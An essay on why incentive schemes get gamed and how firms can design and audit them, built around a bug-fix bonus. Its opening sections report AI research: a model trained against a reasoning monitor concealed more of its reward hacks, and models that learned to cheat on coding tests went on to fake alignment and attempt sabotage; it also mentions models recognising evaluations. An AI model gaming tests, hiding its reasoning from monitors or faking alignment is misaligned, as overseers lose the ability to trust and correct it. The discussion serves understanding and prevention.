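Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a model whose written reasoning revealed that it was reward hacking while repairing code. An obvious response is to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

Google found evidence that penalizing shortcuts can backfire. In a small training run, separate from its production models, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

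Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the model's reasoning, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A developer who read only the reasoning would miss about four times as many hacks as before, and anyone who measured progress by how often hacking words appeared would report a 61% improvement.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was a single small experiment, and the 26% is based on signs of hacking rather than a direct count.

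A manager who punishes staff for admitting that they gamed a measure may get fewer admissions but no less gaming. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. It still uses what the monitors find to repair training tasks, which removes some of the opportunities to cheat without giving the model a direct reason to hide its reasoning.

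### Wider misbehaviour after learned cheating

Reward hacking may also affect how a model behaves outside coding tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its products. The model learned to cheat. In separate tests, it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had harmful goals, and attempted sabotage. The training had not directly rewarded any of these behaviors.

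Three changes reduced the wider misbehaviour. The simplest was to stop the model from learning to cheat, for example by fixing the tasks. Another was to make its safety training more varied than ordinary conversations alone. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated, so users may still get code that games its tests, but the cheating spread to other behaviour much less. This is probably because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate passing tests with breaking rules.

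Other researchers have only partly reproduced the result. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a version of the experiment with publicly available models and tasks. The models learned to cheat consistently, and some then behaved very badly in some tests, but the wider misbehaviour was neither consistent nor frequent across all of them. A model that learns to game a test does not necessarily become dangerous, but the experiments give companies a reason to fix gameable training tasks even when the immediate damage is small.

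The reproduction also found that a model's reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't penalise it for mentioning cheating. When models were trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour, they learned to cheat while writing reasoning that described an honest attempt.

### How far the comparison with employees goes

Paying people by count and training models by tests passed are most alike in how the reward affects the work. As in the distortion model, effort goes to whatever raises the count, whether or not the result is useful. Both people and models turn to gaming more readily when honest work stops earning rewards, and both may do it less when they can report a problem without losing out. The inspectors who secretly checked every clock in the Chinese factories served the same purpose as held-out tests.

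Programmers who plant bugs want the bonus, know they are cheating, and may be held back by conscience or fear of dismissal. A model, however, can learn a shortcut without wanting money or approval, because training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Reinforcement learning also changes the model itself, while a bonus leaves most employees' characters much as they were. The Anthropic experiment suggests that this change can extend well beyond the task. Because the reward helps form a model's intentions, a company can't rely on those intentions to resist a bad reward.

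A bonus scheme can work if most of a firm's staff are honest, but training offers less protection of that kind because a model makes so many attempts that even rare shortcuts matter. If a model finds a shortcut once in 10,000 attempts, training would reward the shortcut 1,000 times over ten million attempts, even if it never became more common. Each reward makes the shortcut more likely, so exploiting a small test flaw that no employee would have noticed can become the model's usual method.

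A model's developer has one large advantage over an employer, because it can test the same model again from the same starting point. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same impossible tasks under different instructions and measured how often it cheated under each. An employer can't repeat a month of work under a different bonus, because the programmers remember the first one. A developer who finds a gameable test can also fix it, discard the trained model and retrain from an earlier copy.

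Reruns are less useful if the model can tell it's being tested. thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognises evaluations much more often than earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence on how much this affects its behaviour is mixed. Employees may also behave better during an inspection than afterwards, so both employers and developers need some evidence from ordinary work.

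## Building a scheme that is hard to game

A firm that still wants to pay for bug fixes can remove the incentive to plant bugs by closing the list of eligible bugs before it announces the bonus. Programmers can then earn money only from bugs that existed before they had anything to gain by creating them.

### A closed list

*Clearing your bug log* (Levine, 2008) describes a company that paid for bug fixes over a winter holiday, a story Levine heard from his business partner Chris Wand. Anyone who chose to work during the break got $50, $75 or $100 for each known bug they fixed, depending on severity, provided the testers approved the fix. Whoever fixed the most got about $500 extra. Staff cleared about 100 bugs, so the company paid between about $5,500 and $10,500. The holiday timing also made staff less likely to neglect their ordinary work for the bonuses, and the company wanted any repeat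 to stay outside working hours too.

This is a secondhand account of one success, and Levine doesn't mention how many of the fixes lasted or how many bugs the staff would have fixed in January without the bonuses. The scheme also let people pad their counts. A severe bug can take ten minutes to fix and a minor one a week, so it made sense to start with the quick ones at each price. The $500 prize for the most fixes strengthened that incentive and gave the leaders a reason not to help each other. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together harms cooperation or leads them to collude.

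A closed list protects the firm best the first time it is used. The company was considering repeating the offer over long weekends. Once staff expect another list, they can plant bugs before it closes, or put off fixing a bug in October because it may earn them $100 in December. The safest second list contains only bugs left over from the first, and those are probably harder to fix.

### Who fixes and who approves

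Even with a closed list, programmers can mark bugs as fixed when they aren't, which is why the testers' approval mattered. Whoever approves the work needs to be able to judge it and must gain nothing by approving it.

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* describes how Sears, an American retailer, paid its car mechanics commission on repairs. Customers had to authorise each repair, but they relied on the mechanics to tell them what was wrong, and mechanics talked them into repairs they didn't need. Sears abolished the commission in 1992, when California officials were preparing to close its repair business across the state. Holmström recounts that investigators in Atlanta found cheating at 44 of 56 schools on a 2009 test, where 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers on the test by which they themselves were judged.

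In the Defect Black Market, testers had the skill to judge the work but earned $10 for every bug they logged. A firm can avoid this conflict of interest by paying testers only a salary, and it can assign each fix to a tester at random. If one of ten testers would approve a friend's bad fix, the programmer has only a 10% chance of getting that tester, and any of the other nine might report the attempt. Checking 100 fixes at half an hour each takes about 50 hours of testers' time. This works less well if the firm also judges testers by how many fixes they get through, because the quickest way to clear a fix is to approve it.

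### Subtracting the bugs a programmer introduces

Some firms can't close the list of bugs because they want staff to keep finding new ones. They could pay a programmer for each fix and deduct the same amount for each new bug they trace to that programmer. A programmer who planted a bug and then fixed it would earn nothing from it if the firm traced it, and one who wrote careful code would have less deducted.

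The distortion model shows how much depends on the tracing. Suppose the firm traces a share t of new bugs to whoever wrote them. One unit of fixing raises a programmer's net count by 1, one unit of prevention raises it by t, and one unit of planting raises it by 1 − t. If a planted bug does as much harm as a real fix does good, the formula for the best bonus gives these results:

| Share of new bugs traced (t) | Best bonus | Surplus |
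|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A firm that can trace every bug to its author gets all of the possible surplus, but tracing half the bugs gets it only a third of the way there. Many faults have no single author, so few software teams could trace much more than half without arguments.

Joel Spolsky objects that penalties for bugs lead people to hide them, an effect the model leaves out. A programmer who spots his own mistake may say nothing and hope nobody else finds it. He may also ask a tester to tell him about faults privately instead of logging them. In the small training run described in Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, the penalised AI model similarly mentioned shortcuts less often but showed no sign of taking fewer.

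A firm can partly answer this objection by making no deduction and paying no bonus for the fix when a programmer is the first to report their own bug. Programmers then lose no money by reporting their bugs and can't profit from planting them, but they risk a deduction if they hide one. If the deduction is $20 and someone else has a 30% chance of finding the bug, hiding it costs $6 on average. This doesn't protect testers from pressure, though, and programmers may start avoiding old code where any change is likely to break something. Deductions also stop working once a programmer's bonus reaches zero, unless the firm carries the debt into the next month. These problems outweigh the benefits of deductions if the firm uses a closed list.

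### Waiting to pay

Paying on the day a fix passes its tests rewards fixes that are only good enough to pass. Holmström argues that pay should depend on later information whenever it is valuable. He thinks companies in the 1990s were clearly wrong to let executives sell their share options so quickly. He also supports a proposal to hold part of executives' pay in an account and adjust it as news about the company comes in.

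A firm could hold each bonus for 90 days and cancel it if the bug came back. This would work much like Safelite's rule that installers redo their failed windshields unpaid. The firm can choose the waiting period from its own records. If four in five past bad fixes had failed within 60 days, waiting a year would annoy employees and catch few more.

Waiting to pay does nothing about planted bugs, because someone who planted a bug knows how to remove it for good. It also gives programmers a reason to have a returning bug logged as a new one, so a tester should decide whether two reports describe the same fault. People also have a reason to move things across any fixed date. At the food company Heinz, division managers got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, and they produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying for services they hadn't yet received.

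### Random audits

Audits can make planting unprofitable even when programmers are free to report new bugs. Let b be the bonus, c the cost to the programmer of planting and removing a bug, p the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. The programmer keeps the bonus with probability 1 − p and pays the penalty with probability p, so planting pays if

b(1 − p) − pF > c.

To prevent this, the firm must raise p to at least (b − c)/(b + F). The table uses a planting cost c of $10 and a penalty F of $200.

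| Bonus | Chance of being caught that removes the profit | Share of fixes to audit if auditors recognise half the planted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 0% |
| $20 | 4.5% | 9% |
| $50 | 16% | 32% |
| $100 | 30% | 60% |

A bonus five times as large needs more than six times as much auditing. A firm that doubles its bonus to get more work should therefore budget for the extra audits.

The cost c includes a programmer's reluctance to cheat as well as the time cheating takes, so it varies between people. The firm should use the value of c for its least scrupulous programmer, which may be only what 15 minutes of that person's time is worth.

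A bigger penalty reduces the auditing needed. With a $1,000 penalty, an 8% chance of detection is enough to deter someone from planting a bug to earn a $100 bonus. But a planted bug looks like an ordinary mistake, and a firm that punishes people severely has to be sure they are guilty. Suppose 2% of the bugs staff fixed were planted, and auditors recognise half of those but also wrongly suspect 2% of honest fixes. Among 1,000 audited fixes, the auditors would flag 10 planted bugs and about 20 honest ones, so about two-thirds of their accusations would be false.

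A suspicious fix should prompt a review of the programmer's earlier bonuses. The review can clear an innocent programmer, and it means that anyone who plants another bug risks losing all the money from earlier ones. Like held-out tests for AI systems, the audit should also check something the approving tester didn't, such as who wrote the faulty line and how long before the bug was reported.

### More measures, or weights nobody knows

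Audits check the work that programmers claim bonuses for, so they can't reveal work that was neglected. The usual answer is to measure that work too. Thiele, citing an earlier paper, notes that a firm with enough suitable measures can get exactly the mix of effort it wants. If one measure tracks only fixing and another only prevention, paying equally for both encourages the right mix.

However, extra measures may mostly shift effort from one task to another. Thiele describes a business school at the University of Rochester that changed its evaluations and rewards in the early 1990s to improve teaching. Teaching improved significantly, but research output fell. The trade may have been worthwhile, but a manager who looked only at the new measure would not have seen the drop in research.

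People can also use a published formula to work out which task earns the most for the least effort. Staff can usually judge this better than the firm can, because they know which tasks they find easy. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, studied a scheme in which the firm announces two pay formulas that weight the tasks differently. A coin toss decides which formula applies, and workers learn the result only after they have done the work.

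Suppose a programmer can do 20 jobs in a month, either fixing bugs or writing tests. If each job pays $20, someone who finds fixing slightly easier will write no tests. Now suppose a coin toss at the end of the month decides whether fixes pay $30 and tests $10, or the other way round. Twenty fixes earn either $600 or $200, while ten of each earn $400 for certain. Both choices average $400, so anyone who dislikes risk has a reason to split the work.

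In their model, some workers prefer the first task and others prefer the second. No open formula that pays a fixed rate per unit of each task could get both kinds of worker to do both tasks. Letting workers choose from a menu of such formulas didn't help. The coin toss did better than any of these when workers only slightly preferred one task to the other, or when they strongly disliked risk and the firm could measure both tasks accurately.

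Uncertain weights add risk, which the firm has to pay workers to bear. Ederer and colleagues find that an open formula is better when the firm already knows which task each worker prefers, when workers don't mind risk enough to hedge, or when the firm has little need for a balance between the tasks. In Holmström's basic model, which has only one task, adding randomness to pay is also usually a waste. The only reason to use uncertain weights is therefore to keep workers from neglecting a task.

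Hiding exactly how work will be scored is an old idea that has had little testing. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. In 2004 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood recommended more randomness in scoring English hospitals, which had been gaming a published list of indicators. *U.S. News* ranked American law schools using published weights, and schools cut full-time places to raise their students' median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates. The hospital and law school cases show that published formulas get gamed, but they don't show that hiding the formulas would have prevented it.

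Uncertain weights also do nothing to stop planting, because a programmer who plants a bug and writes the test that catches it scores on both measures, whichever way the coin lands. Staff who distrust the firm may suspect it of choosing the cheaper formula after seeing the results, though tossing the coin in front of them would help.

### A supervisor's judgement

A good supervisor can see things that no formula covers, such as a programmer making 40 trivial fixes in a week when the website was down. Investment banks use this kind of judgment even though their employees' work is easy to count. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* cites a 1988 study which found that banks tracked the fees each banker brought in, but also put a lot of effort into judging the quality of the deals and how well the banker trained junior staff. Even traders, whose results the banks could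 measure daily, got much of their pay as a discretionary bonus.

The paper also considers letting the supervisor adjust how much the count is worth after seeing the work. The contract states how the firm counts fixes but deliberately leaves vague what it will pay for them. The supervisor could then pay in full for a hard repair and very little for many spelling corrections, which deals with padding better than a fixed price list.

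A firm that bases bonuses on judgement can save money by claiming that the work was poor. Workers will believe in the bonus only if breaking the promise would cost the firm more than keeping it. Suppose a trusting relationship with a programmer is worth an extra $50 a month to the firm, and the firm discounts the future at 1% a month. The relationship is then worth $50/0.01, or $5,000, so the firm can credibly promise a bonus of up to $5,000. If the programmer is likely to leave soon, and this raises the effective rate to 10% a month, the limit falls to $500. Judgement therefore works best in stable teams, and firms with high turnover have to rely more on the count.

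A firm can remove its own temptation to underpay bonuses by fixing the total bonus pool in advance and letting the supervisor decide only how to divide it. The supervisor can still favour friends or discriminate by sex or nationality, and staff may find it easier to please the supervisor than to do good work. The paper leaves supervisor bias to later research and suggests studying the use of several evaluators. Having two supervisors rate the same work separately, with written reasons, at least makes favouritism easier to spot.

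The firm also can't see how carefully a supervisor checks the work. Thiele finds that hiring a supervisor to measure it tends to pay off when the free count is badly distorted and the supervisor's assessments are precise enough. If the count is already fairly good, the firm does better by spending the money on improving its measurements directly.

### Paying the team

Sharing the bonus across a team removes most arguments over who deserves credit for a fix and gives people a reason to help each other. It also makes planting bugs less attractive to someone acting alone. In a team of eight, a $20 bonus pays each member $2.50, so a member who plants a bug and bears the whole $10 cost loses $7.50.

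Splitting a $20 bonus equally among a team of eight reduces the reward for honest work as much as the reward for planting bugs. A programmer who spends ten hours on a hard bug gets $2.50 for it, or 25 cents an hour, and may leave it for someone else. The team can also agree to plant bugs together. If all eight plant one each, every member pays $10 and collects $20, the same profit as under the individual bonus. All eight have to keep the secret, but none of them gains financially by telling.

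A team bonus is safer if it depends on a result the firm cares about, such as fewer failures for customers or the overall results of a plant (as at Small Parts, a supplier to carmakers).

### Limits on how many items count

Another way to discourage padding is to count only a few items from each person. A group of theoretical computer scientists proposed this for academic hiring in 2026, when AI was making papers much faster to produce. Hiring committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. They would also test how well the candidate understood the works, for example in a blackboard talk. Lance Fortnow, a former department head, recommended the proposal in a blog post that appears on the same page as Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He passed on a saying that "Deans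 can't read but they can count" and complained that researchers were publishing the smallest results that conferences would accept.

Under such a rule, splitting one good result into three papers would use up all three places. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European committees and funders already work this way, and that for these jobs papers "4 up through infinity do not count". Applicants still attach a full list of publications, however, and Huiberts has served with committee members who kept counting until someone reminded them of the institution's policy. The rule also limits only what the committee reads. If one paper in ten turns out well, a candidate who generates thirty will have three good ones to submit, so the test of understanding is as important as the limit.

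Limits have done less to control volume. For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allowed each author to appear on at most five submissions. It had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC said it expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and many more without such measures. In early November 2026, it listed 1,665.

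A limit of five affects only people who would otherwise have submitted six or more. If a thousand authors each go from one paper to two, submissions double and nobody comes near the limit. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, introduced looser limits for 2027, with 20 papers for most authors and one for newcomers, and its submissions rose from 20,000 to 60,000. The limits may have had some effect, since both conferences might have received more submissions without them. But these figures show that a limit per person is a poor way to hold down a total when the number of people, or what each one can produce, is growing.

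It also matters which authors a limit applies to. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced a limit of two submissions a month to the research archive arXiv, which had received 40,363 papers in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. The limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns. Ten co-authors could submit 20 papers a month between them. STOC's limit covers every listed author, which prevents this but gives a group a reason to leave an author's name off their sixth paper.

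STOC also requires an author to appear in a 20- to 30-minute video explaining each paper, which may do more than the limit. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Making the video takes an afternoon for authors who understand their work, but those who let an AI write the paper have to learn what it means first. The list of 1,665 dates from before the video deadline, so it can't show how many papers the requirement removed.

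A firm could similarly ask programmers to spend five minutes explaining the cause of each bug to a colleague before they collect the bonus. That would expose people who had only covered up a bug, but not those who had planted one, since they would already know the cause.

### Weakening or dropping the reward

A smaller bonus reduces every kind of gaming. In the audit table, a $10 bonus needs no audits, because planting a bug costs as much as it earns. Holmström points out that lowering the reward for quantity also indirectly rewards quality, because people give up less pay when they take their time. A firm that can't measure quality well may have no other way to reward it.

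Safety rules and inspections don't always make up for a strong reward. Holmström thinks that pressure on BP's exploration arm to be more aggressive probably contributed to the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. There were safety rules, but it was hard to check how strictly people followed them, and a slight delay in repairing a backup system must have looked like a small risk.

Firms can also get work done without a bonus by assigning it. A manager with a list of 70 old bugs can assign them to three programmers for the next two weeks. Before offering a bonus for the same work, the firm should have a reason to think that assigning it would fail, for example because everyone is needed elsewhere during working hours.

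### The $20 bonus, redesigned

Suppose a firm has such a reason and wants to replace its flat bonus of $20 per bug. Its records contain 12 hard bugs and 60 easy ones. As before, fixing a hard bug takes ten hours and is worth $2,000, while fixing an easy one takes an hour and is worth $50.

The firm first closes the list of eligible bugs. A product manager who can't earn the bonus then sets the payment for each bug at 10% of what fixing it is worth, so a hard bug worth $2,000 to fix pays $200 and an easy one worth $50 pays $5. A randomly chosen tester on a fixed salary approves each fix, and the firm pays the bonus 90 days later if the bug hasn't returned. The firm gives no prize for the most fixes.

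The $200 payments create a new temptation to cover up a hard bug in an hour and claim to have fixed it. With the same $10 cost and $200 penalty as before, the firm needs a 47.5% chance of catching this. If auditors recognise half of such claims, the firm has to audit all 12 hard fixes, which takes 24 hours at two hours each. It doesn't need to audit the easy fixes, because $5 is too little to be worth cheating for.

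| Work | Bonus per hour at $20 a bug | Bonus per hour after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a hard bug | $2 | $20 |
| Fixing an easy bug | $20 | $5 |
| Planting and removing a bug | $80 | $0 |
| Covering up a hard bug in an hour | $20 | $0 on average, after penalties |

The scheme now pays most for the work the firm wants most. If staff clear the whole list, the firm gets fixes worth $27,000 for $2,700 plus the time of the programmers, testers and auditors.

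Programmers can still game this scheme. Code review earns nothing, so they will neglect it if they do the fixes during working hours. If they know how to fix a bug, they can lobby the product manager to describe it as valuable. A fix can also hold for 90 days but make the program harder to change, which an auditor with two hours may not notice.

The prices may be wrong, since nobody knows how long a bug will take until someone has fixed it. Programmers will try several bugs, keep those that turn out to be quick and quietly drop the rest. The firm can let each programmer reserve only one hard bug at a time and ask them to write down what they learned before giving it up, but programmers can avoid both rules by investigating a bug without reserving it.

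The biggest remaining risk is a second round. If the firm announces that the scheme will return next year, its programmers will have a year to prepare the list.

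## Checking whether a running scheme is being gamed

Besides auditing random fixes one at a time, a firm can often find signs of gaming by comparing totals and looking for patterns across thousands of fixes in records it already keeps. All of these patterns have innocent causes too, so the firm needs the same figures from before the launch for comparison. It should collect them before anyone hears about the bonus, because programmers who know it is coming may save fixes for it, making the earlier figures too low.

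Whoever runs the checks shouldn't benefit from a high count. In the early 2000s England's National Health Service gave each hospital and ambulance organisation a star rating that depended heavily on waiting times, and managers with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, point out that much of the data came from the organisations being rated, and that nobody audited it systematically. The government also wanted good results, so it had little reason to check the data closely.

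### Compare the count with an outcome nobody is paid for

If programmers close many more bugs but customers report as many failures as before, the extra fixes have probably done customers little good. Customer reports serve the same purpose as held-out tests for AI coding systems, as long as nobody's pay depends on them.

English hospitals had a target for how many patients spent less than four hours in the emergency department. In 2004/05 the official figure was 96%, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been out within four hours. One reason for the gap may be that some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them in time, a wait that patients would count but the official figure left out.

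The gap doesn't prove that hospitals cheated. Patients may misremember how long they waited, and many hospitals had old recording systems. The survey figure had also risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that waits really had become shorter. A survey from before the target would have shown how much of the 19-point gap already existed then.

Checking outcomes that the scheme doesn't reward can also reveal neglect. One hospital shortened waits for new eye patients and met its target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. According to a parliamentary report that Bevan and Hood cite, the hospital's own incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

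To check a bug bonus, the firm should track the failures customers report relative to the number of customers. Suppose programmers close 180 bugs a month instead of 100, while customers still report 50 failures. If the number of customers has grown from 10,000 to 12,500, reported failures have fallen from 5 to 4 per thousand customers. That 20% improvement is still small compared with the 80% increase in fixes.

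The return may be small for good reasons. Some customers will still be using an old version, and programmers may have fixed real faults that customers rarely encounter. The firm can allow for the delay in upgrading by comparing failures per customer in the first 60 days after each release. If they haven't fallen after two or three releases, it should look more closely at what programmers are fixing.

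### Look for bunching at thresholds and deadlines

Suppose a firm pays $400 to anyone who fixes 20 bugs in a month. Before the bonus, 14 of 200 monthly totals were 18 or 19 bugs, and 12 were 20 or 21. Afterwards, 4 are just below the threshold and 38 are just above it. The bonus has evidently changed how people work or how they record their work, and the firm needs to find out which.

English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before star ratings were introduced, some managed only 40%. After the target became central to the ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%. The number of responses normally falls fairly smoothly with each extra minute, but some services' records had a spike at eight minutes and far fewer responses just after it. An official study found that a third of services had "corrected" response times to bring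 them under the limit.

A crew that hurries can also cut a nine-minute journey to seven and a half. Comparing the recorded times with something the service can't edit, such as telephone records, helps tell faster journeys from altered times. Services could also meet the target without changing any times. They reportedly moved ambulances from rural to urban areas, which would have made the average faster while people in the countryside waited longer. The share of calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services, so they may not all have been counting the same kind of emergency.

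The most expensive case of bunching comes from business software. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studies a vendor that paid salespeople a higher commission rate the more they sold in a quarter. *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star*, also by Larkin, describes such a scheme at a large vendor, where a salesperson with no other sales that quarter earned 2% on a $250,000 deal, or $5,000, while one with more than $6 million of other sales earned 24%, or $60,000.

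Salespeople could gain a lot by moving a deal into a busy quarter, and they could offer a 20% discount without asking anyone. On a $250,000 deal, that discount would cut the price to $200,000 and the commission to $48,000, which is $43,000 more than the salesperson would earn on the deal at full price in a quiet quarter. If the customer would have paid full price three months later, the vendor loses $50,000 in revenue and pays the extra $43,000 in commission.

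According to *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013), a blog post on Larkin's research, 75% of sales closed on the last day of the quarter. This doesn't show that commissions were the cause. In a comment on *The Cost of Comp Plans*, Kwak's (2014) summary of the study, a reader with 25 years in the industry objected that managers press for sales at the end of each quarter and that customers have learned to wait for end-of-quarter discounts.

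Larkin's method partly answers this objection. He studied nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, he worked out how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, then estimated how the discount varied with that difference. Prices were significantly lower when the salesperson had a financial reason to close the deal in that quarter. General pressure at the end of a quarter wouldn't by itself produce that pattern, because salespeople face it whether or not the timing suits their commission. Larkin also ruled out the possibility that the vendor was simply charging different customers different prices.

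He estimated that the mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8% of its revenue. The average deal was about $350,000, so the loss on all the deals in the study would be roughly $160 million to $220 million. The scheme's net cost may have been lower than this cost of gaming because, as Kwak notes, the commissions may also have made people work harder.

Bunching at a threshold can be honest. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu (2021) studied sales teams in 103 Chinese clothing shops, whose commission rate rose at three levels of monthly sales. The teams served walk-in customers, so they could hardly move sales from one month to another. Sales still bunched at the thresholds. Average sales were also higher on the last days of months when a threshold was within reach than on ordinary days, when the threshold made no difference. The teams most likely treated the thresholds as shared goals and worked harder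 to reach them.

A firm with a bug bonus can look at the fixes that took people past the bonus threshold. If they are much smaller than fixes from earlier in the month, programmers are probably padding their counts. If the code was ready two weeks before it was submitted, the programmer was probably saving the fix for a month when it would count toward a bonus. If the fixes look ordinary, people may just have worked late.

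The firm should also record every change to the targets, since a manager who can lower a target doesn't need to falsify results. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2013) used data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to their own quotas. He estimated that the managers' interest in meeting those quotas explained 13 to 15% of the decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their targets.

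### Look for patterns that honest work rarely makes

Chicago's schools gave pupils multiple-choice tests every spring, and from 1996 a school with too many low reading scores could be put on probation. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had altered pupils' answers or told pupils what to write. Good teachers also produce high scores, so a high score alone would have been poor evidence of cheating. Jacob and Levitt looked instead for classes that were unusual in two ways.

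One sign was a large gain in scores that disappeared the following year, when the pupils had to take the test without help. If g is a class's rank for gains this year, from 0 to 1, and g′ is the same pupils' rank next year, the score for suspicious swings is

g² + (1 − g′)².

A class at the 50th percentile in both years scores 0.5 out of a possible 2. A class at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th next year scores about 1.7.

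The other sign was a strange set of answers. Jacob and Levitt combined four measures of this:

- how unlikely it was that a group of pupils would give the same answers to a run of consecutive questions by chance
- how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test
- whether they matched much more closely on some questions than on others
- whether pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

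In honest classes, strange answers and suspicious swings in scores have little to do with each other. Suppose 5% of classes with ordinary answers have a suspicious swing. Without cheating, the share among classes with the strangest answers should be only slightly higher. If it is 25%, cheating probably explains most of the difference. Jacob and Levitt used this method to estimate that serious cheating took place in 4 to 5% of classrooms each year, without having to decide which individual classes were guilty.

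The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses moderate cheating. When Jacob and Levitt changed six answers for half the pupils in a class, it detected fewer than 60% of the altered classes. When they changed three answers for a quarter of the pupils, it detected 4%. But it rarely flagged good teachers. When they simulated a teacher whose honest work helped half the class answer six more questions correctly, the method flagged that teacher only 2% of the time.

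In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt test the method on new cases. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) describes how specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version of the test a few weeks after the original and kept the answer sheets under close guard. The table gives the reading results in points. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. The figures for the random group combine reading and maths.

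| Classes | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange answers and a large gain | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Strange answers, no large gain | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

Pupils had less reason to try hard on the retest, but that can't explain the large drops, because the other two groups kept nearly all of their gains. The maths results were less clear. Suspected classes with large gains lost 10.7 points, but their remaining gains were still above the city's average. Jacob and Levitt think this is because their method for choosing the classes favoured those with large gains, and so included some that had really learned a lot.

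A software firm can also look for two signs that seldom occur together in honest work. To catch programmers and testers who collude, as in the Defect Black Market, it could count how often a programmer takes under 15 minutes to fix a bug reported by the tester whose bugs they fix most. Either sign alone is common, since some bugs are easy and some people work on the same part of a program. If the share of fixes with both signs rises from 2% before the bonus to 9% afterwards, the firm should investigate the increase.

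### Trace who introduced each bug

The most direct check for planted bugs is to find out who wrote the faulty code. Programmers keep their code in version-control systems, which record who changed each line and when. The SZZ algorithm, which takes its name from its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, uses this history to work back from a fix to the change that probably caused the fault:

1. Find a change that fixed a bug, usually from its description or a link to the bug report.
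2. List the old lines that the fix altered or deleted.
3. Look up the most recent earlier change to each of those lines.
4. Discard any change that someone made after the bug was reported, since it can't have caused the fault. The changes that remain are the suspects.

If Damon, the programmer in the Defect Black Market, had written "Or" on Monday and replaced it with "And" on Wednesday, the algorithm would have traced his fix to his own change from Monday.

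SZZ makes several kinds of mistake. If a colleague had re-indented Damon's line before the tester reported the bug, a simple version would attribute the bug to the colleague. A fix that only adds a missing check has no old lines to trace. If a programmer tidies up unrelated code while fixing a bug, the algorithm may attribute the bug to whoever wrote that code. It can also miss a fault caused by a change to a different file.

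Researchers have developed many variants to avoid these mistakes, but measuring their accuracy is hard because it requires knowing which change really caused each bug. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, searched for fixes in which the developers had named the change that caused the bug, checked these by hand, and used them to test several variants. *SZZBench* (2026) instead uses histories constructed so that the cause of each bug is known.

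Error rates depend on the variant of the algorithm and on how a team writes and records its code, so a published rate may not apply to a firm's own projects. The firm can measure its own rate by asking experienced programmers to trace about a hundred old fixes by hand and comparing their answers with the algorithm's.

Suppose a firm runs SZZ on all fixes from the six months before and the six months after a bonus, and counts how often programmers fixed faults in code they had written themselves in the previous 30 days.

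| | Before the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 400 | 600 |
| Fixes that SZZ could trace | 320 | 480 |
| Traced to the fixer's own recent code | 48 | 168 |
| Share of traced fixes | 15% | 35% |

Traced fixes rose by 160, and repairs to the fixer's own recent code made up 120 of that increase. If these repairs had stayed at 15% of traced fixes, there would have been 72 in the second period instead of 168, so the additional 96 need explaining.

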